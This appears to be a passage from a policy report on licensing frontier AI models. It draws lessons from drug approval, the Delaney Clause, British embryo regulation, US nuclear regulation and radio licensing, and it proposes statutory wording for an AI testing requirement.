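Drug regulators can also see what companies are doing. Companies register their trials with the FDA, hospitals take part in them, and insurers usually won't pay for an unapproved drug. American banking agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. AI developers run most of their tests in private, though this has begun to change. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to an outside assessment of its models and safety practices by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The following month METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times.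 One voluntary arrangement provides much less oversight than a national inspectorate would, but it shows that outsiders can measure things that only the developer used to know.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval may not exist yet, and that governments could create them by learning from lighter rules. They acknowledge that the most severe harms might leave no chance to apply those lessons. Regulators could sensibly start by basing licences on what they can already inspect, such as data-centre security, and add judgments about a model's abilities as the tests improve. The statute could grant the power to make those judgments from the start, for use once the tests are good enough.

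### Whether a licence could be enforced

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject licensing altogether in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argue that malicious developers would ignore the law, and that the government could catch them only by watching data centres ever more closely. Training also keeps getting cheaper, so licensing would delay these developers by a few years at best. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, and they estimate that Falcon, a leading open model in 2023, cost less than $1 million to train.

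Narayanan and Kapoor also think licensing would make AI riskier by leaving fewer models in use. If thousands of apps run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit all of them, and a job applicant it scores poorly may be rejected everywhere. They would prefer academics, companies and nonprofits to build and examine advanced models openly. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) suggests another alternative, incident reporting and third-party audits under government oversight, which would need much less new government capacity.

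The enforcement argument is strongest against a permanent ban on a fixed ability and weakest against a licence for the newest models. Enthusiasts may eventually reproduce today's most advanced models, but few organisations can pay to develop the next ones. That work requires enormous data centres, which cloud companies and electricity suppliers would almost certainly notice. A foreign developer could still escape an American licence, and Carpenter and Ezell consider international agreement much more important for AI than for drugs. They cite an encouraging precedent in Europe, which used to regulate drugs less strictly than the United States but moved towards the American standard instead of weakening it.

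The delay a licence would provide depends on how fast training costs fall. A 44-fold fall in seven years is about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of a training run would take about 13 years to fall from $1 billion to $1 million. At a threefold annual fall, it would take a little over six. Companies could use even six years to fix the software flaws that a dangerous model would exploit. If they didn't, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right that the licence had only postponed the problem.

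Their two arguments, that licensing would reduce competition and that developers could easily ignore it, also partly conflict, because a licence that was easy to ignore would not reduce competition much. A badly designed licence could still stop a law-abiding start-up while missing a criminal group, so licensing is worthwhile only if enforcement is good.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, raise the opposite objection. In their view, nobody can reliably tell which models will prove dangerous, so regulators who judge models one at a time will approve some dangerous ones. Companies would then carry on as before with "a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams quotes them. This is a serious problem for any release licence that depends on today's tests, but less so for requirements that inspectors can check directly, such as locks, logs and staff vetting.

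### When approval becomes a formality

A licensing system that approves most applications may still be working. The FDA approves most of the drug applications it decides on, largely because companies abandon weak drugs during trials. A better sign than the approval rate is whether AI developers ever withdraw an application, delay a release or change a model because of what the regulator asks. If they announce launch dates before the regulator has decided, they presumably expect approval. Shares in a small drug company can halve when the FDA turns down its main product, so if an AI developer's shares never move on a licensing decision, investors consider approval certain.

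Developers can also fail to meet a licence's conditions and still keep the licence. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that after five years the makers had completed 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. An AI regulator should publish how many conditions it has set and how many developers have met, along with the share of models that avoid full review because they are classed as minor updates.

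The regulator may also begin to approve things it used to refuse, although neither the law nor the evidence has changed, as the Commerce Department did with Nvidia's chips for China after months of lobbying. The clearest warning would be if a developer kept its licence on the same terms after a serious incident and its next model passed on schedule. Other developers would then conclude that they have little to fear from the regulator.

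## Fixing rules in statute or delegating them

If a legislature writes a condition into statute, only another public vote can change it, whereas an agency can quietly relax a condition it set itself. But a statutory rule reflects the assumptions of the year it passed, and AI changes fast. Delegated rulemaking lets an agency revise a rule as evidence comes in. New leadership can use the same freedom to weaken the rule, delay updating it or stop bringing cases.

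The American airbag rule shows how officials can undo a delegated rule. In 1966 Congress told the government to set safety standards for cars and left the details to officials. Over the next decade and a half, they issued about 60 notices on airbags and automatic seat belts. They adopted a requirement, amended it, dropped it, brought it back and dropped it again, all without a vote in Congress to repeal the 1966 law. The Supreme Court overturned the last withdrawal in 1983, and Congress required airbags by statute in 1991.

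The early signs of this kind of failure are repeated delays to compliance dates, a growing number of waivers, and fewer enforcement cases while accidents continue. They are hardest to spot when the statute sets only a vague standard, such as the "public interest" that American broadcasters must serve. When a statutory rule fails, its text instead stays the same while officials narrow its definitions, avoid using it, or wait for the legislature to exempt whatever the public would miss.

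### The Delaney Clause

In 1958 Congress added the Delaney Clause, named after Representative James Delaney, to federal food law. It says that no additive "shall be deemed to be safe if it is found to induce ..." in people or animals. The clause bans such additives however small the risk. The FDA's parent department first called the clause redundant, then dropped its objection in the two weeks before the floor debate (Turner 1998, *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*). Congress extended the ban to colourings in 1960.

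Supporters of the Delaney Clause assumed that few additives caused cancer. A government scientist who argued for a ban in 1957 could name only four direct additives, eight colourings and three classes of contaminants as suspected carcinogens. Merrill (1988), in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*, explains how that assumption failed. Between 1930 and 1979, the smallest amount of a chemical that laboratories could measure shrank by a factor of up to ten million, so they found many more substances in food. They also tested more chemicals on animals, and more of them caused tumours. The clause therefore threatened more products each year, although Congress had not made its wording stricter. In 1962 Congress had loosened it to allow carcinogenic drugs and feed additives for livestock, as long as an approved test found no residue in human food.

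Merrill, a former chief counsel of the FDA, describes how the agency avoided applying the Delaney Clause. The FDA decided that industrial pollutants in fish were not "additives", because they served no purpose in the food. In 1973 it proposed allowing selenium in animal feed, arguing that selenium caused tumours only at doses that also damaged the liver. By 1988 the agency had used the clause only four times to keep a substance out of food.

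The agency rarely tried to apply the clause, but in 1977 it proposed to ban saccharin, an artificial sweetener that had caused tumours in rats. Consumers, manufacturers and doctors who treated diabetic children protested. Congress suspended the ban for two years and renewed the suspension four times over the next decade, but left the clause in force for everything else. Merrill concludes that "some ingredients are too important to ban". A legislature would probably treat an AI model that hospitals relied on the same way.

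The FDA then tried to create an exception for tiny risks. In 1986 it approved two dyes for cosmetics and external drugs, although both caused cancer in laboratory animals. It estimated the lifetime risk from one of them, Orange No. 17, at no more than one in 19 billion. If all 240 million Americans had used the dye for life, there would have been about one chance in 80 of a single extra cancer. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the clause allowed no such exception. The law had spared saccharin because more people wanted it, even though the FDA had put its risk far higher, at roughly one in 10,000.

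Pesticides led to another lasting narrowing of the clause. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had been holding back newer, seemingly safer pesticides because they were possible carcinogens, while older, more dangerous ones stayed on sale because they were hard to cancel. Resources' *Resolving the Delaney Paradox* describes how the EPA tried in 1988 to allow any residue that posed a negligible risk, but environmental groups sued and won. The agency then prepared to cancel many pesticides, including the fungicides that strawberry growers depend on.

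In August 1996 Congress took pesticide residues out of the definition of a food additive and put them under a new standard, "a reasonable certainty of no harm", with an extra margin of safety for children. The House vote was 417 to 0. Newspapers reported that Congress had repealed the clause. Turner, who defends the clause, points out that it still covered additives, colourings and animal drugs, and that a bill to soften those provisions never reached a committee vote. *The Nation's New Pesticide Law*, by the campaign group EWG, estimates that the clause had applied to perhaps 80 of 8,000 food uses of pesticides.

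The latest test was Red No. 3, a cherry-coloured dye used in sweets and icing. The FDA barred it from cosmetics in 1990 because it caused cancer in male rats, but left it in food. According to Fortune's *FDA bans red dye No. 3 from foods* (2025), the agency explained that the dye causes cancer in rats in a way that does not apply to people. CSPI's *Red 3*, published by a consumer group that campaigned against the dye, attributes the decision to leave it in food to pressure from the maraschino cherry industry. The group and others petitioned the FDA in 2022 to apply the clause. On 15 January 2025 the FDA (2025) revoked its approval "as a matter of law", but said the evidence did not support claims of a risk to people. Food manufacturers have until 15 January 2027 to stop using the dye.

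A fixed rule can therefore still be enforced after decades of neglect, because outsiders can hold an agency to the rule's wording. If the law had said only that additives must be safe, the FDA could have told the petitioners that the dye was safe and would probably have won in court. The drawback was that the FDA had to ban a dye it considers harmless to people.

For AI, a ban is dangerous if its reach depends on how sensitive the tests are. Suppose a law barred the release of any model that had ever helped a tester with a cyberattack. As testers improved, nearly every useful model would fail, and the regulator would start looking for exceptions, as the FDA did.

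### Fourteen days and a licensing authority

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 combined a fixed limit with a regulator that has wide discretion. No licence can allow a researcher to keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory past 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak (the first sign of the body's layout), whichever comes first. Breaking the limit is a crime that carries up to ten years in prison. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority decides which clinics and research projects to license within that limit.

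The authority used its discretion to move well beyond what Parliament had discussed in 1990. In 2001 it agreed in principle to let a couple choose an embryo whose tissue would match their sick son, and in 2004 it relaxed its policy so that more families could do the same. Opponents argued that only Parliament could allow this, but Britain's highest court ruled in 2005 that the Act empowered the authority to do so. Parliament wrote the practice into statute in 2008.

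The definitions in Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 proved less durable. The Act described an embryo as the product of fertilisation, which cloning does not involve. In November 2001 a judge ruled that cloned embryos fell outside the Act, and Parliament had to rush through a ban on implanting them in a woman. Higher courts later held that the Act did cover them. Embryo-like structures grown from stem cells have since raised a similar problem, and in 2024 British researchers wrote a voluntary code for them.

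A major revision of the Act in 2008 left the 14-day limit unchanged. This is weaker evidence of durability than it looks, because until 2016 no laboratory had kept an embryo alive for anything like 14 days, so the limit had restricted almost no research. Two teams then reached about 13 days and stopped. Once the limit began to restrict research, pressure to change it grew, and in late 2024 the authority backed an extension to 28 days. The authority can't grant an extension, so supporters have to make their case to Parliament in public.

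The authority also survived an attempt to abolish it. In July 2010 a new government, looking for savings, planned to split the authority's work between a general health inspectorate and a proposed research regulator. In 2011 Parliament gave ministers the power to transfer the authority's functions. Most respondents to a 2012 public consultation objected, and ministers dropped the plan in January 2013. Clinics and scientists had good reason to keep a specialist regulator, since its licence reassured the public about work that many people found disturbing. The 14-day limit would have survived abolition, because it is in the Act and would have bound whichever body took over.

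### What American courts require

American drafters have less freedom to delegate than British ones. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming a power of vast economic and political significance to show that Congress clearly granted it. The EPA had tried to shift electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources under its authority to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The Court found that phrase too vague to authorize such a large step.

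This doctrine makes the problem of indispensability worse, because a loosely worded safety power would become harder to defend in court as developers grew. A judge might see an order suspending a start-up's model as routine, but the same order against a company worth more than $1 trillion would probably raise a major question. The Court was also suspicious because the EPA had relied on a provision it had seldom used, so an AI power left unused for years could meet the same suspicion.

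*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference, the 40-year-old practice in which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means. But the Court accepted that Congress can expressly give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to define a term. Judges then check that the agency stayed within its limits and gave good reasons.

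The nondelegation doctrine prevents Congress from giving away its power to make laws. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), opponents used it to challenge a fund that charges telephone companies to subsidise service for poor and rural customers. The Court upheld the fund six to three because Congress had said whom it should help, which kinds of service it could support, and that the money should be "sufficient" for the purpose. This satisfied the traditional test, under which Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Three justices wanted a stricter test, so a careful drafter would give the agency more guidance than the current test requires.

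The table gives illustrative wording for a federal AI office.

| Purpose | Risky wording | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a dangerous model | "The Office may take necessary safety measures" | "The Office may prohibit the training, internal use or release of a covered model, including one in wide commercial use" |
| Updating a definition | "A frontier model is a highly capable model" | "The Office shall define 'frontier model' by rule, considering training compute, tested abilities and number of users" |
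| Guiding the agency | "The Office shall regulate AI in the public interest" | "The Office shall require precautions sufficient to prevent the harms listed in this Act, and no others" |
| Keeping an unused power alive | No provision | "The Office's failure to use a power does not narrow it" |

Congress has to specify what the agency may do and why, but it can leave technical questions to the agency, such as which models are dangerous enough to regulate. Some of these questions have no obvious answer yet. For example, Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should happen if a regulated model discovers a more efficient design, and a developer uses that design to train new models with too little compute for the rules to cover them.

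### Delegation in the European Union

EU law lets the legislature authorise the European Commission to change "non-essential" parts of a law through a delegated act. The AI Act uses this method for its compute threshold, among other things, but the core duties stay in the Act itself. The European Parliament or the member governments can block a delegated act within three months, and can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power.

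Congress can't copy this veto. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. To stop an agency from weakening a rule, Congress therefore has to write the limits in advance.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but leaves the finer detail to a code of practice. The code, which independent experts drafted, describes how providers can do so. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The code can change without a vote in the European Parliament, which makes it easy to update but also the easiest part of the system to weaken.

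The code was due in May 2025 and appeared that July. If it had not been ready by August, the AI Act would have allowed the Commission to issue binding rules in its place but not required it to, so a Commission that wanted to avoid conflict with developers could have done nothing.

Ritchie and colleagues recommend a "flexible, principles-based regulator" for the most advanced AI development in Britain. Such a regulator could adapt quickly, but a later government could weaken its rules just as quickly unless some of its duties were fixed in statute.

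### A hybrid clause for AI

A legislature could fix a small duty in statute and delegate the rest. A clause on testing might read:

1. **Minimum duty.** A covered developer may not release a covered model until an independent evaluator has tested it for the dangers listed in this Act and the Office has received the full results.
2. **Power to add.** The Office may by rule add dangers to the list, set testing methods, and require tests before internal use. It may not waive or reduce the minimum duty.
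3. **Deadline.** The Office shall issue testing rules by 1 July 2029, and shall revise or renew them, with reasons, every two years.
4. **Default.** If the Office misses a deadline, two independent evaluators must test each new covered model, and the developer must wait 60 days after submitting the results before releasing it. This lasts until the Office issues the overdue rule.

The minimum duty requires a procedure and doesn't ban any particular result, so better tests won't make it stricter the way better chemistry made the Delaney Clause stricter. The duty has to be modest because the agency can't correct it if it's wrong.

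The default that applies until an agency decides matters because delay helps whoever the default favours. When Congress tightened the law on colourings in 1960, it let manufacturers keep using existing colours provisionally until the FDA had confirmed that the colours were safe. Manufacturers had no reason to hurry the agency, which was still deciding on Orange No. 17 in 1986.

Congress did better with hazardous waste in 1984. It distrusted the EPA's leadership, so it set a series of deadlines for rules on treating waste before burial. It also included a default of the kind lawyers call a "hammer". If the agency missed the final deadline, in May 1990, companies could no longer bury the remaining untreated wastes. Industry therefore needed the rules on time, and the EPA completed the last major set on the day it was due.

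| If the agency misses its deadline | Who wants it to act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The old rule continues | People who think the old rule too weak | Delay can last for decades |
| Its latest proposal becomes final | Whoever dislikes the proposal | The agency can avoid proposing anything |
| A stricter temporary rule applies | Developers | The legislature may postpone it |
| All new releases stop | Developers and their customers | The threat may not be credible |

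The sample clause uses a stricter temporary rule because public protest might lead Congress to block a complete stop, as it did the saccharin ban. Suppose the president who takes office in January 2029 appoints a head of the Office who opposes regulation and issues no rule. From 2 July, the temporary rule requires a second evaluator and a 60-day wait for each new model. Hospitals can keep using the models they already have, so the public has little to protest about, but developers lose two months on every release and will press the Office for a rule. A sunset clause would instead reward the head's inaction by letting the law expire.

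The head of the Office could still end the default by issuing a weak rule, perhaps one that accepted an hour of testing. The statute should therefore let outsiders petition for a stronger rule, as the campaigners against Red No. 3 did. It should require the Office to answer by a deadline and let the petitioners challenge that answer in court. American courts rarely order an agency to bring a case, so the statute should also let someone else, such as a state attorney general, sue developers who violate the clause. Otherwise, a head who ignored violations could make it meaningless.

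## Atomic energy regulation before there was a nuclear industry

American atomic energy is the closest precedent for setting up a regulator before an industry exists. In 1954, three years before the country's first full-scale nuclear power station opened, Congress made it illegal to build or run a civilian reactor without a federal licence. The statute set that requirement and left an agency to decide how safe a reactor had to be. The requirement has lasted 72 years. But Congress also told the agency to help the industry grow, and took twenty years to separate the two jobs.

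### From state monopoly to private reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved control of atomic energy from the army, which had developed it to make bombs, to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The government owned all the fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Private companies could not use atomic energy commercially, but none of them lost a business, because no reactor had yet produced useful electricity. That year the United States also proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected.

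The ban on commercial use lasted only eight years. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, attribute its end mainly to officials' Cold War fear that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop civilian reactors first and gain influence abroad. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors under licence, and gave the AEC three jobs: making weapons, encouraging commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock conclude that these jobs "proved to be incompatible" within one agency, even though they wrote as the regulator's official historians. Their account of these years condenses Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom* (1984).

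The AEC approved plants in two stages. It granted a construction permit if it had "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and run the plant safely, and an operating licence once the finished plant met all its safety requirements. There were too few reactors to support general standards, so the AEC judged each application separately. A panel of part-time outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gave a second opinion.

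Few companies wanted to build nuclear plants, which cost far more than coal plants and looked at least a decade away from making a profit. In 1955 the AEC offered to do research for them in its own laboratories, subsidise some of their own research and lend them fuel without charge for seven years. Many in Congress wanted faster progress, and a 1956 bill that would have made the AEC build six reactors narrowly failed. Refusing a private application would therefore have strengthened the case for government-built reactors, which the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, opposed.

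### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The reactor, later named Fermi 1, was a fast breeder, designed to make more fissile material than it used. Engineers knew much less about this type than about water-cooled reactors. The advisory committee told the AEC that it had "insufficient information" to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public.

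The AEC's own staff were more optimistic, because the company had agreed to run tests. In June, Strauss told Congress that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony on 8 August, although the AEC was still reviewing the application. On 2 August the commissioners approved the permit by three to one. They labelled it "conditional", meaning the company had to resolve the safety doubts before it could operate the reactor. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but said waiting "might delay a very important program".

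The AEC refused to give Michigan's governor the advisers' report, and offered it to its oversight committee in Congress only if the committee kept the report secret. The committee asked its staff whether separate agencies should promote and regulate atomic energy. The staff advised against a split, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. In 1957 Congress instead established the advisory committee by law, made its reports on licence applications public, and required a public hearing on every reactor application.

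Three labour unions challenged the construction permit for the Fermi reactor, and a federal appeals court set it aside. The U.S. Supreme Court restored it in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). The Court held that Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure, so the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could leave its definitive safety finding until the company applied to operate the plant. It refused to assume that the AEC would then approve an unsafe reactor. Justice William Douglas argued in dissent that once a company had invested millions, the pressure would be in its favour, and no agency would want to be responsible for an expensive plant that could not be used.

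Douglas was applying the argument about declining leverage to a single plant. An AI regulator that first examined a model at release would have the same problem, since the developer would already have paid to train it. The nuclear regulator partly addressed the problem Douglas raised in 1989, when it created a combined licence that settles most safety questions before construction begins.

Fermi 1 started up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant flow, and two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies melted. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) points out that no radiation escaped and that the accident did not seriously test the reactor's layers of protection. The reactor was therefore safer than its fiercest critics claimed, but the AEC lacked the evidence to know that when it issued the permit.

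### A limit on liability

Private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, more than any other American industry could get but far less than a serious accident might cost. General Electric said it would stop work on a plant in Illinois unless Congress provided more coverage. Consolidated Edison said it would finish its plant near New York but not load the fuel without it.

Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which added $500 million of government cover per accident and limited the industry's liability to the total, $560 million. Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry a "blank check". An AEC study that year estimated that a worst-case accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage, of which the cover would have paid for about 8%. Congress could vote for more money after an accident,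 but victims had no guarantee that it would.

Anderson used the industry's need for the bill to get his licensing reforms through. The AEC disliked the new rules on hearings and advisers' reports but accepted them because they were in the same bill.

Congress first limited reactor owners' liability for ten years, to help a new industry. It has renewed the Price-Anderson Act ever since, most recently in 2024, when it extended the Act to the end of 2065. Reactor owners now pay for the cover themselves, but their liability is still limited, though to a much higher amount. A legislature that offers AI developers protection from lawsuits in return for oversight, as Ball proposes, should expect that protection to be hard to withdraw.

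### How the double mission ended

The AEC's two jobs became harder to combine once the industry grew. Manufacturers sold four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's licensing and inspection workload rose by about 600%, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%.

The new reactors were also much larger than any in operation. AEC experts realised that if one lost its cooling water, the melting fuel might break through the containment building, the last barrier between the reactor and the public. Safety therefore depended on the emergency cooling system, but the AEC had diverted money to the fast breeder programme from research on existing reactor types, including tests of emergency cooling.

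In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small, electrically heated model of a reactor. About 90% of the emergency water escaped through the break that had caused the leak, without reaching the core. The model differed so much from a real reactor that this did not prove the system would fail, but the AEC tried to keep the results from the public, and even from its oversight committee in Congress, while it prepared new rules. The AEC was under pressure to license plants faster and was seeking money for the breeder reactor.

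The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) feared delays, so it planned to rely on other agencies' assessments and to consider environmental objections at hearings only if someone raised them. Campaigners sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" made "a mockery of the Act". The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, decided not to appeal and told the industry that the AEC would no longer fight the industry's political battles. Outsiders had used a general environmental law to force the AEC to change, after Congress had left the AEC to judge how to apply the atomic energy law.

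Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974. Critics had long objected that the AEC regulated the same industry it promoted, and the oil crisis also led President Nixon to seek an agency that would license plants faster. One new agency took over research and promotion. The other, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over licensing and safety in January 1975.

### Too lenient, then too strict

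The Fermi permit and the secrecy over emergency cooling are strong evidence that the AEC was too lenient. Splitting the AEC did not immediately change the regulator's habits. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread the problem, and about half of one reactor's core melted. Containment held, and later studies found no increase in nearby cancer attributable to the accident. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the warning. A presidential commission found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy" in important NRC offices.

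Most of the evidence that the NRC became too strict comes from the following two decades. It issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978, and operators complained that constant new requirements distracted them from safety. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, the first reactor took six years to get from construction permit to operating licence, while the second, which was under construction at the time of Three Mile Island, took 13. In a 1994 study, 41% of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution from the NRC for refusing its requests, although utilities had paid for the study.

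President Trump's order on nuclear licensing, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), makes the strongest numerical case. Between 1954 and 1978, the government authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed. Only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since then have entered commercial operation.

The NRC was only partly responsible for these numbers. Orders had slowed before Three Mile Island, and utilities placed no new ones for decades after 1978. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors, but companies built only two of them, because costs rose sharply and natural gas became cheap. Changing safety requirements had helped to raise construction costs in earlier decades, but issuing those licences faster would not have made the other 12 reactors profitable.

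A regulator can also be both slow and lenient. By 1970, the average wait for a construction permit had risen from about a year to more than 18 months according to Walker and Wellock, or 37 months according to Longstreth and colleagues. Meanwhile, the AEC was neglecting research on emergency cooling. It had too few staff to decide quickly or check thoroughly. In 1997, when utilities were complaining about harsh inspectors, Congress's auditors found that the NRC was tolerating declining safety at some plants.

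### The rewrite of 2024 to 2026

Congress changed the NRC's mandate in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which the Senate passed 88 to 2. The Act requires the NRC to license efficiently and not to "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. It also lowers some of the fees applicants pay.

Trump's order, Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, went further. It criticised the NRC for guarding against remote risks instead of promoting nuclear energy, and declared that the NRC's mission includes "facilitating nuclear power". Under the order, the NRC must decide within 18 months on an application to build and run a new reactor, and within a year on one to keep an existing reactor running. The order also gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to finish a "wholesale revision" of its regulations.

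It did not meet that deadline. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports that its main changes to reactor licensing and oversight were only proposals in September. That month, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the work would continue "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). Changes to radiation protection and the scope of environmental reviews were also proposals.

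The NRC had settled several narrower matters by early December:

- In March it finalised an optional licensing route for new types of reactor. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the rule drops the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable", the usual standard for radiation doses, and refers to the NRC's general radiation rules instead. Congress had asked for this route in 2019, so the order was not its origin.
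- In October it let companies support their applications with test data from Energy and Defense Department reactors. After critics warned of weaker safety standards, the NRC added a clause confirming that the standards had not changed, as FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports.
- In November it set strict deadlines for hearings in which opponents challenge a licence. The rule applies to cases announced from 3 December. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the NRC dropped a plan to restrict representation by people who are not lawyers.

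Another November rule would narrow the role of the advisory committee that had doubted the Fermi reactor. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee would no longer routinely review licence renewals. It would also lose its right to propose new rules and receive an answer within 90 days. The change takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. The committee will survive because the 1957 law requires it, but the NRC can remove duties that the law doesn't mention.

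AI's demand for power was one of several reasons the administration gave for these changes. The order lists AI first among the energy-intensive industries that nuclear power could supply, and also cites national security and foreign rivals. Murphy also lists electric cars and cryptocurrency mining as sources of demand. NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment* reports that a White House official referred more directly to "AI data centers" when describing a companion order on reactors on federal land. The Energy and Defense Departments can authorise those reactors without the NRC.

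### What early authority secured

The parts of the early system lasted for very different lengths of time.

| Provision | How long it lasted |
|---|---|
| Ban on commercial use (1946) | Eight years |
| Government ownership of all fissile material (1946) | Until 1964 |
| Licence to build and run a reactor (1954) | Still in force |
| One agency that promotes and regulates (1954) | Until January 1975 |
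| Safety advisers required by statute (1957) | Still in force |
| Limit on liability (1957) | Still in force, renewed until 2065 |

The strictest control ended first, because companies wanted to enter the field and the government wanted them to. Licensing lasted partly because it was useful to licence holders. In 1969, Minnesota told a plant to keep its radioactive releases to about 3% of what the AEC allowed. The courts struck down the limit because only the federal government could regulate radiation from nuclear plants. A federal licence therefore protected companies from stricter states, although the AEC soon proposed cutting permitted releases about a hundredfold.

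The NRC could still use its authority after the country came to rely on nuclear power. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed closed for two years. This is encouraging for supporters of early authority, but other power stations could replace one plant's output. An order to close every reactor would have been far harder to carry out, because nuclear power supplied nearly a fifth of the country's electricity.

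Establishing regulatory authority early did not keep it independent of efforts to promote nuclear power. Congress separated regulation from promotion in 1974, but the ADVANCE Act and the 2025 order have restored part of the promotional mission without repealing that separation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, says the orders have "compromised the political independence" of the NRC, partly because the agency must now submit rule changes to the White House. Nieh rejects this and says the NRC still makes its own safety decisions. However, the president had dismissed an NRC commissioner in June 2025, the first dismissal of a sitting commissioner in the agency's history, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*.

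### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

The pressures that produced the double mission also exist in AI. American officials fear losing an AI race to China much as they feared losing a nuclear one to the Soviet Union, which gives them a reason to want the regulator to help the industry. Qualified people are scarce, and a similar shortage was the main argument against a separate nuclear regulator in 1956. The FRONTIER Act would put its new AI office in the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to promote American business. That would repeat the AEC's mistake unless the statute gave the office its own safety mission and kept the rest of the department out of its decisions.

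The government had much more control over atomic energy in 1954 than it has over AI now. It owned the fuel and could refuse to lend it to a company that broke the rules. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, which private companies make and own. Reactors had come out of a secret military programme, so the government also held most of the technical knowledge and employed many of the experts, whereas AI developers know more about AI than the government does.

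Nuclear plants are also few and hard to hide. By 1962 the United States had only 14 power reactors running or under construction, and inspectors could visit every one. The data centres that train frontier models are similarly hard to hide, but a stolen or published model can run almost anywhere.

The most important difference from AI is that utilities accepted licensing in 1954 because the same law let them into a business that had been closed to them. AI developers are already in business, so a licence would only restrict them. But they still want such things as federal land, faster approval of power plants and protection from lawsuits, and Congress could make these conditional on accepting a licence.

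## Broadcast licensing and the decline of the public-interest standard

Unlike the nuclear utilities, American radio stations were already in business when Congress imposed strict licensing on them in 1927, and the larger stations wanted it. Broadcasters still need a federal licence, but the duties that came with it had weakened so much by the 1990s that almost any station that asked could renew its licence.

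### The interference crisis of 1926

The Radio Act of 1912 let the Secretary of Commerce license radio transmitters. When broadcasting began around 1920, the department assigned each station a wavelength and hours of operation. In 1923 a court ruled that the secretary, Herbert Hoover, could not refuse anyone a licence. *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (Hazlett, 1987) describes how Hoover then tried to limit the Zenith Radio Company to two hours on Thursday nights. In 1926 another court ruled that he couldn't do that either. Hoover stopped trying to regulate stations, and nearly 200 new ones started broadcasting over the next seven months, often on wavelengths already in use.

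Late that year an Illinois judge ruled that an established Chicago station had gained a right to its frequency by using it first, and ordered a newer station to broadcast at least 50 kilocycles away from it. If other courts had followed him, stations might have come to own frequencies and trade them like land.

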